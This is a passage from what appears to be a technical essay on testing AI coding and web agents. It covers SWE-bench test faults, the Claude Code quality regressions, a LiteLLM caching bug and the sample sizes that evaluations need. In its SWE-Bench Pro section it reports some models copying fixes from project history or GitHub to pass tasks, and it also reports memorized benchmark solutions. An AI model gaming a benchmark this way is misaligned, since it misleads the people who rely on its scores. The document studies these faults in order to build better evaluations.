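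    run_trial(task_1, WritesFile("answer.txt"))
    files = run_trial(task_1, ListsFiles()).output
    assert "answer.txt" not in files
```

The first test shows that each task is solvable and that an agent cannot pass it by doing nothing. If the reference solution runs the whole task, repeating the test regularly will also reveal when a task breaks, as happened with the CORE-Bench paper whose data went offline. The second test checks that one trial leaves no files for the next. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, leftover files let Claude read earlier attempts.

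Scripted replies can test other parts of the harness. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when a provider refuses a request because of a rate limit, some agents fail silently and the harness records the failure as a wrong answer. A mock model can return a rate-limit error, and the test can assert that the harness retries the request or marks the trial as invalid. Another mock can report 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, so the test can check the cost that the harness calculates.

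A reference solution cannot reveal every grading fault. If it submits the exact stored number, the test passes even when the grader would reject a correctly rounded answer. The tests therefore also need correct answers in other forms and answers at the limit of what should pass. Anthropic mentions several tasks from the research organisation METR whose instructions were to reach a certain score, although the grader required agents to exceed it. A scripted answer with exactly the stated score would have failed, exposing the mismatch before any model attempted the task.

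## SWE-bench Verified and the limits of unit tests as graders

SWE-bench combines a live evaluation with programmatic tests. An agent with a real model writes a patch, a set of changes to a program's code, for a problem reported on GitHub. Fixed unit tests then check whether the patch passes. However, programmers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, and an agent may solve the problem in another way.

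### From a GitHub issue to a verdict

Each task comes from a pull request that resolved an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check that the agent solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that the agent broke nothing else. A patch must pass every test in both groups.

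Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from the web framework Django, which has a form element for entering dates. If a request contained an extremely large year, Python raised an `OverflowError` and the code crashed. The issue asks for the crash to stop. In simplified form:

```python
# The human fix
except OverflowError:
    return "0-0-0"

# Another reasonable fix
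except OverflowError:
    return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"

# The fail-to-pass test
assert read_date(year=HUGE_NUMBER, month=12, day=1) == "0-0-0"
```

The test fails on the old code because the function crashes before it returns anything, and it passes with the human fix. The other fix also stops the crash and returns what Django already returns for other invalid dates, but it fails because the test expects "0-0-0", a value that does not appear in the issue.

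### Why OpenAI created the Verified subset and later dropped it

OpenAI found many such faults in the original 2023 benchmark. The company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software issues.

Scores then rose quickly. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the best models of early 2025 could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks. A year later the record was 80.9%, but it had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It advised other developers to stop too.

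OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | Tests for the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the issue |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues; the tests cover all three, the description only one |
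| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% error rate applies only to these tasks, which were selected from the hardest in the benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500. An agent that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, barely above the record at the time.

OpenAI also found signs that models had memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

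The company then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original fixes. GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix exactly after seeing a snippet of the issue, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's identifier.

GPT-5 had the correct answers while it asked the questions, so it could have given some of them away. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. But it gives no overall rate of memorization, so its evidence shows that memorization happened but not how many points it added to any model's score.

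Memorization and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the issue leaves out, an agent can guess the name, infer it from the surrounding code or remember it from training. A model that has seen the fix therefore has an advantage unrelated to programming skill.

### Correct patches that fail

Finding overly strict tests used to require expert reviewers. Aggarwal and Hu instead gave each task's description and tests to two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task's tests as too strict only if both judges answered no. On tasks that human audits had already labelled, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

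The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. On average, the 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. That gap alone doesn't show that the failed patches were correct, because the flagged tasks might also be harder.

Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks. The old code still had to fail the new tests, while the human fix and patches that had passed before still had to pass. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them passed.

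Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% passed the loosened versions. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers inspected some of them and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

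The upper limit, if all of them were correct, is that each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks and roughly a third of all their failures would be grading errors.

METR found far fewer wrong rejections. Maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one issue. With a sample that small, the true share could be as high as 19%. The maintainers could also reject a working patch for being badly written, so their standard was stricter than correctness. METR also tested older agents, and the share of unfair failures should grow as agents improve, as it did on CORE-Bench.

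### Wrong patches that pass

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three coding agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original pull request had changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, and the agents' success rates fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

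They also had a language model write tests that gave different results for the agent's patch and the human fix. This exposed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one SymPy task, the program wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off, even though the coordinates were real numbers. The human fix corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also let imaginary coordinates through. The benchmark's tests didn't cover that case.

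A patch that behaves differently from the human fix isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches by hand and were certain that 22 were incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong and that counting them as solved inflates scores by roughly 6 points.

A later study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher rate of wrong patches passing the tests. It used a language model to write plausible but wrong patches, then added tests that rejected them, which is a form of mutation testing with more realistic faults. Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (20%) failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

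The stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues found through manual review that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required patches to match details of the human fix, and they corrected those tests. Excluding those tasks, the stronger tests reject 15% of the patches.

Even some of the remaining rejections are open to argument. One issue is a request for Django to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", so 25 patches that skip the conversion passed it. They fail the added test, which uses a password that isn't text. Yu and colleagues consider these patches incorrect, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so someone else could call the conversion an unstated requirement.

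Adding the two kinds of error together doesn't give a corrected score. Loosening tests would raise a typical leading submission by at most 9 points, while strengthening them lowered scores by an average of 14.6. Both changes also reordered the leaderboard, and both depend on someone's interpretation of what an issue requires.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A correct patch can still be unwelcome, for example because it is long-winded or ignores a project's conventions. METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches for 95 issues. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 were the failed patches described above.

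The maintainers worked on private copies of the projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR divided agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

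After this adjustment, the agents' scores averaged 24 points lower with maintainers than with unit tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, but they also found patches that did not fix the issue or broke other code.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from just 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. If maintainers would really accept 55% of such human fixes, METR's figures imply a gap of about 16 points, so the finding would still hold.

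A second, much weaker finding is that the maintainers' scores seemed to improve more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

Several other features of the study limit how far it applies:

- The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects better prompting to help.
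- The maintainers couldn't run tests or automatic style checks, and may have recognised some of the old human fixes.
- METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the agents look better than they would in a real review.
- The newest model was from 2025, and all the patches came from one agent harness.

### In defence of unit tests

Unit tests apply the same standard every time, whereas maintainers in the human baseline rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. Unit tests can also grade more work than any group of maintainers could, such as the 60,000 trials that Bjarnason and colleagues ran.

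METR still regards benchmark scores as useful evidence for comparing models. Epoch AI, a research group, once described SWE-bench Verified's error rate as relatively low. It was more concerned that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, so a high score shows skill at small fixes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

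Rankings can be more reliable than scores. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found that 25 of 98 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, had a test that depended on a name or file path the agent could not have inferred. Removing those tests barely changed the ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, the rankings of the 30 agents before and after Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests had a correlation of 0.82. A team can probably trust such a benchmark to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but not to choose among the top five.

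### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI promised harder and more varied tasks with code that models had not seen. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, while engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks put the share at 34.1%. Some tests required details that the tasks didn't state, and others let incomplete fixes pass.

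Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as too strict, but the researchers could not measure false alarms because they had no set of sound Pro tasks. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The estimates differ partly because reviewers disagree about which details a good programmer could infer.

Agents could also look up the answers. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* explains that the containers held each project's full version history, including the human fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied from that history.

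In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests, but this team usually left the tests alone and added the missing requirement to the instructions. For example, one task asks the agent to list the applications on a Mac. The test required the name "Sample" for a folder called `Sample.app`, and no agent had solved the task. Once the instructions said to remove the `.app` ending, all five agents did. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, had to solve each revised task from its instructions alone. The team discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the human fix was written, because explaining the requirement would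 have given away the solution.

The new version also blocks internet access during the run. Before this change, one model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. Without access, it still solved only 237 of them.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. That leaves almost no room to compare the best models, although a harder subset of 51 tasks still separates them from weaker ones. Dan and colleagues suggest using the full set as a regression test. The fixes for these tasks are still public, so models may have memorized them.

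### Newly written benchmarks

No single benchmark had replaced SWE-bench Verified by late 2026, and some developers still used it. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 included results on both Verified and Pro, with a footnote stating that Anthropic's checks had flagged possible memorization.

Several newer benchmarks use tasks that engineers wrote specifically for them. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with one of these, DeepSWE, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. DeepSWE has 113 tasks whose solutions never went into the public projects. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. *Auditing DeepSWE* reports that four of the benchmark's reference solutions fail their own tests, so it may have faults too.

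Cognition developed FrontierCode to try to close the gap that METR measured. The company worked with more than 20 open-source maintainers to write criteria, including code quality, for 150 tasks. A patch scores zero if it has any flaw that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than Pro's, but this is Cognition's assessment of its own product.

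Companies also keep some benchmarks private. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE. Keeping tasks private makes them harder to memorize but prevents outsiders from finding faulty tests. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those on private benchmarks, to come with an audit record, and criticizes OpenAI for not publishing which tasks it found to be broken.

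*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) offers a compromise, with 24 public tasks and 76 private ones. Before release, each grader must give full marks to the reference solution and none to unchanged code. Nearly half of the tasks also have extra patches that the grader must classify correctly. Some are correct alternative solutions, which would expose an overly strict test, and others are lazy or deliberately deceptive, which would expose a weak one. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full marks in all five runs.

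## Faults that passed the checks at Claude Code and LiteLLM

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
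| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April for some users, 20–24 April for others | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems.

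Some users gathered evidence themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it towards editing first. The audit also reported less reasoning. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied as bcherny that a recent change had hidden the reasoning from stored transcripts and that this had probably influenced the analysis. The hidden reasoning would not explain the shift towards editing first, because the files still contained the tool calls. According to Fortune (2026), several users cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

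### A lower default for reasoning effort

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort setting affects how long Claude reasons, how many files it reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before it returns to the user.

Claude Code had used high effort for Opus 4.6 since the model's release in February. Some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The team accepted the slight loss of quality in exchange for speed.

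Anthropic's release notes described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" (reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*). Claude Code also showed users a message about the change. Most people kept the new default, but one user told Cherny that he learned of it only after output quality fell, and that he had lost perhaps a day of work. When Axios asked about the complaints in mid-April, Anthropic pointed to a six-week-old post by Cherny on how to change the setting (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

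Anthropic's account dates the reversal to 7 April, but that release covered Team and Enterprise customers and those who paid through the API or a cloud provider, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Individual Pro and Max subscribers got the high default for the two affected models only in the releases of 20–24 April, according to Anthropic's summary of them. Max subscribers, whom the March release notes had named, therefore waited almost seven weeks.

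A programmatic test can check that the harness sends the chosen effort setting, but not whether the setting is a good choice. Live evaluations had measured the loss of quality, but they couldn't show whether users would accept it. Separate results for long and difficult tasks might have helped, since an overall average could hide a larger loss on those tasks. Anthropic could also have given the new default to a random share of users and compared their complaints with everyone else's. The share who switched back would have been a poor measure of acceptance, because most people keep the default.

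Some complaints had another cause. In a separate exchange, Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had set high effort on every request. In the turns where Claude had invented details, such as a list of software packages, it had generated no reasoning. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Anthropic's account of three problems does not include this one. An evaluation harness that logged reasoning tokens for each turn could have shown the pattern, while a total for the whole session might have looked normal.

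### A caching bug in resumed sessions

Claude Code's main agent keeps its prompt cache, the saved processing of a prompt's unchanged beginning, for an hour. If a user comes back after a longer break, the whole conversation has to be processed again, which costs the user money or uses up part of their usage allowance. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, estimates that keeping the cache through users' pauses would have cut costs by at most 20% for its Claude sessions and 6% for its Codex sessions.

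Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after more than an hour away. Claude Code was supposed to delete older reasoning once, when the user returned, and then go back to sending the full history. Instead, it instructed Anthropic's servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning on every later request in that session. Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

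The bug also changed the history on every turn, so requests kept missing the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported that their usage limits ran out too fast. Ordinary breaks from a session caused similar complaints, which made the bug harder to recognise. Two days after the fix, Cherny joined a discussion prompted by *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026) and named cache misses in long sessions left for over an hour as one of the main causes.

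The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by employees. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, run only inside Anthropic, involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The team took more than a week to find the cause.

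The rule itself was simple enough for a programmatic test. This sketch uses a scripted model and a fake clock, so nobody has to wait an hour:

```python
def test_old_reasoning_is_cleared_once():
    clock = FakeClock()
    model = ScriptedModel([text("Done.")] * 4)
    session = Session(model, clock)

    session.send("Fix the login page.")
    clock.advance(minutes=61)
    session.send("Now add a test.")
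    session.send("Run the test.")
    session.send("Update the documentation.")

    cleared = [r.clears_old_reasoning for r in model.requests]
    assert cleared == [False, True, False, False]
```

With the bug, the list would be `[False, True, True, True]`. A test that stopped after "Now add a test" would pass, because clearing the reasoning at that point was correct. The test also has to inspect the requests, because the scripted replies never change. A second version of the test could send a message while a tool is still running. Anthropic found that this started a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning from its current work.

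This test is easy to write after the incident, but writing it beforehand required someone to think of a session that resumes after a long break and then continues for several turns. Stale sessions are routine for some people, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

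Live evaluations are likely to miss such a bug too. Evaluators normally start each trial in a new session and run it without a break, so no session goes stale. An evaluation harness could load a long saved session, set its last activity to two hours ago and give the agent several more tasks. Running the same session without the break would show whether the break made a difference.

Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have found the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the reviewer also raised many false alarms.

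### A limit on the length of replies

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task required more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations in use showed a regression.

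While looking into the complaints, the team ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit in its next release. The line had been in use for only four days, starting on the day Opus 4.7 came out, so complaints about it would have been hard to separate from reactions to the new model.

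A programmatic test could not have measured the line's effect on code quality, but it could have limited the damage. The team wrote the line to address a tendency in Opus 4.7, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A test could have built the prompt for each model and checked that the line appeared only in the prompt for Opus 4.7.

The evidence for the drop is incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how many trials each one had. If it ran 20 and true performance hadn't changed on any of them, the chance of at least one statistically significant drop at the usual 5% level would be about 40%. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If the two models' results were independent, the chance of a significant drop in both models on at least one of the 20 evaluations would be about 1%.

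InfoQ reports that a Reddit user claimed length instructions remained in the prompt after their announced removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, and InfoQ takes the resulting improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This evidence is weak because the script changed several things at once and only one person judged the results.

### How many trials a 3% drop takes

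*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to work out the size of an evaluation from the smallest change a team wants to detect. For two versions tested in independent trials, with true pass rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of trials per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unchanged agent would appear to have changed in one comparison out of 20. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the evaluation would detect a real drop of the given size four times out of five.

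Suppose the agent's pass rate falls from 70% to 67%. The part in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.2211, or 0.4311, and the squared difference is 0.0009. The formula gives about 3,760 trials for each version.

Using the same tasks for both versions reduces this number. If one version gets an easier set of tasks by luck, its score rises for a reason unrelated to the change, but with shared tasks both versions benefit equally. As in the calculations of *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the two versions' results on the same task. The part in square brackets becomes

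p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Anthropic doesn't say whether "3%" means three percentage points or 3% of the original score. If the original pass rate was 70%, a 3% relative drop would be 2.1 points, which would take about twice as many trials to detect as a three-point drop.

| Correlation between versions | Trials per version, 70% to 67% | Trials per version, 70% to 67.9% |
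|---|---|---|
| None (independent trials) | 3,760 | 7,620 |
| 0.5 | 1,880 | 3,810 |
| 0.8 | 750 | 1,520 |

At a correlation of 0.5, which is realistic for coding tasks, the two versions get different results on about 22% of the tasks. The old version passes and the new one fails on 12.3% of all tasks, and the reverse happens on 9.3%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, and their method gives a similar answer. By that method, detecting a 3-point drop takes four full runs of 500 tasks, or 2,000 trials, per version.

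Few teams have 1,880 different tasks, but they can run a smaller set several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, for typical pairs of models tested on the same tasks, averaging repeated runs cut the smallest detectable difference to between a quarter and a half of what it was without averaging. Repetition removes only the chance variation between runs, so it won't reveal that a length limit harms long explanations if none of the tasks call for one.

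A clean result from a small evaluation is weak evidence that performance hasn't dropped. With a correlation of 0.5, a single run of 100 shared tasks would detect the 3-point drop about 9% of the time, and one of 500 about 30%. Retrying failed tests, as some gates do, would make such a small drop even harder to detect.

Larger evaluations are expensive. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per trial, comparing two versions with 1,880 trials each would cost about $6,900. Testing the removal of each of 20 prompt lines separately against the same baseline would cost about $73,000.

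### Correct replies and a higher bill at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that converts an application's requests into the format each model provider expects and passes them on. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a fault in July 2026 that affected customers who ran Claude Code through LiteLLM on Bedrock, Amazon's model service. Claude's replies stayed correct, but the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled.

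The fault began on 28 May, when Claude Code started sending system messages in the middle of conversations. These messages contain instructions from the application and used to come only at the start of a prompt. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the first model to accept them mid-conversation, the same day, but older models rejected them there with an error. Claude Code's changelog omitted the change.

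Claude Code decides which features a model supports by looking for a version number in the model's name. Some customers had given their models names such as `bedrock-claude`, which contain no version number, so Claude Code assumed the models supported the new messages. Sessions with older models failed partway through. One customer wrote a patch that moved every system message to the start of the prompt, and LiteLLM included the patch in its 4 July release.

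The patch stopped the errors but made caching far less effective. Suppose a conversation has 40 messages and Claude Code adds a system message at the end. A provider could normally reuse its work on all 40, but the patch moved the new message in front of them, so the prompt no longer matched the cache from that point on. LiteLLM found that this happened about every three turns.

A token read from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, while writing one to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes of storage or twice the price for an hour. The share of tokens read from the cache in ongoing sessions fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. If the rest were five-minute writes, the average price of an input token would rise from

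0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215

times the normal price to between 0.73 and 0.96 times, or 3.4 to 4.5 times as much as before. Total spending rose less, which makes sense because customers also pay for output tokens, and the fault did not affect their price.

LiteLLM's engineers tested the patch with single requests and saw the error disappear. The human reviewer saw a small fix with passing tests and no explanation of why the messages existed. The automated reviewers did not flag the effect on caching. No test or monitor measured cache reads, and even a strict grader of Claude's replies would have passed all of them.

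A programmatic test of the outgoing request could have revealed the fault. In this sketch, `as_prompt` puts the parts of a request in the order in which the provider reads them:

```python
def test_new_system_message_keeps_the_beginning():
    before = translate(chat, model="opus-4-8")
    after = translate(chat + [system("Do not edit files.")],
                      model="opus-4-8")
    assert as_prompt(after).startswith(as_prompt(before))
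```

The test passes only if the new prompt begins with the old one, unchanged. It runs without a model, but whoever writes it has to know that applications send system messages in the middle of conversations. LiteLLM's engineers did not know that when they accepted the patch.

A customer noticed the higher spending on 6 July and reported it on 8 July. The engineers reproduced the problem the day it was reported. The fix, released on 10 July, moves the messages only for models that would otherwise reject them. The customer confirmed a full recovery on 13 July. One of Bedrock's two interfaces for Claude accepts system messages only at the start, so sessions that use it still lose part of their cache.

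The new regression tests fail on the old code, and new tests against the real Bedrock service fail if a system message makes a session lose its cached history. LiteLLM later extended these live tests to Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A weekly test now runs many sessions that resemble Claude Code's and fails if errors, cache reads, cache writes, response times or spending deviate from their baselines. On 21 July the engineers were still working on a scripted session that grows to about 250,000 tokens.

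LiteLLM also no longer accepts a bug fix based only on artificial requests. Engineers have to reproduce the fault with traffic from the real application and understand its cause.

A check on cache reads might also have caught the bug in Claude Code, but only if the test resumed a stale session and then continued it. Deleting the reasoning on every turn made those requests miss the cache.

### Gradual rollout and Anthropic's other remedies

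Anthropic said that more of its employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that its code reviewer would see more of the related repositories. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt, and to continue the ablations. It also added a written instruction to limit changes meant for one model to that model. These measures don't include a programmatic test for stale sessions.

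Anthropic promised a gradual rollout and a soak period for any change that might make Claude less capable. In a gradual rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. A soak period keeps the change at one stage long enough for slow faults to appear, such as a bug that occurs only after an hour's break. If the company chooses the users at random, it can also compare them with everyone else over the same days. Anthropic could have measured the effects of overlapping changes separately by 
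choosing a new random group of users for each change.

A rollout uses real sessions as trials, but these have no grader, so the company has to rely on signals such as complaints. Suppose 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint and a faulty change raises this to 3%. By the sample-size formula, detecting the increase takes about 3,800 sessions per group, which a popular product can collect quickly. But if the fault affects only sessions resumed after a long break, and these are one in ten, the overall rate rises only to 2.1%, and detecting that takes about 315,000 sessions per group. Comparing only resumed sessions reduces the requirement to about 3,800 of them per group, but someone has to think of separating them.

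Later reports show that Anthropic has kept some of these practices, but they don't show that the practices have prevented faults. In May, Anthropic released Opus 4.8 with high effort by default. Willison reported in July that Anthropic's employees get Claude Code's new features first. This can expose faults early, but it conflicts with the aim of having employees use the same version as the public. Differences between the two versions had helped to hide the caching bug.

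InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude wrote about 90% of the team's code, and that one pull request had gone through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The caching bug had also passed several reviews, so the number of rounds is weak evidence of how many faults still reach users. Counting the regressions users found before and after April would be better evidence.

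## Evaluations on the open internet and Anthropic's suspension of them

The tests missed the caching faults in Claude Code and LiteLLM because they did not resemble real use closely enough. A team whose agent uses websites can make its tests more realistic by running them on the real sites, but there the agent can place an order or submit a form that reaches a stranger.

### Stored, copied and live websites

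Benchmarks for web agents vary in how much of the real web they include. The table is based on a comparison in *ClawBench* (2026), which introduces the last benchmark listed.

| Environment | Examples | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pages from recorded sessions | Mind2Web | Choose the next step on a fixed page |
| Copies of websites on the team's own servers | WebArena, VisualWebArena | Read and change things without affecting anyone else |
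| Live websites, mainly for finding information | WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web | Search and browse current pages |
| Live websites, including forms and orders | ClawBench | Complete every step except the last, which the harness blocks |

*WebCanvas* (2024) adapted 542 Mind2Web tasks to live websites and found that models that were competitive on stored pages were not always competitive on live ones. The best agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, completed 23.1% of the tasks.

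*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web and had people judge the agents' results. Most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. They struggled with limits on numbers and dates, explored too little and relied too heavily on keyword searches. These agents used models from early 2025 or before, so the figure doesn't describe current agents.

A fair test of how much harder the live web is than simulated sites would give one agent the same tasks on a live site and on a copy made the same day. Subtracting live-site scores from simulated-site scores does not measure that difference when the tasks also differ.

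ClawBench is designed to test agents on tasks that change something, such as orders and applications, without placing real orders. To book a restaurant table, for example, an agent finds the restaurant, selects a time, enters the customer's name and presses the button to confirm. The harness blocks the request that would make the booking. An LLM judge then assesses the run from a detailed recording.

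This makes the end of the task somewhat less realistic. The restaurant's site might have rejected the phone number or offered a different time, and the test can't show how the agent would have responded. Developers also have to know beforehand which request the harness must block for each task.

### Why live results are hard to repeat

On a live site, a team can't keep the date, records or page layout constant, or restore them after each trial. The cheapest direct flight next Friday changes from day to day, and a redesign can move a button the agent needs. The location of the agent's IP address can also affect the results, so *WebCanvas* recommends keeping the set-up the same.

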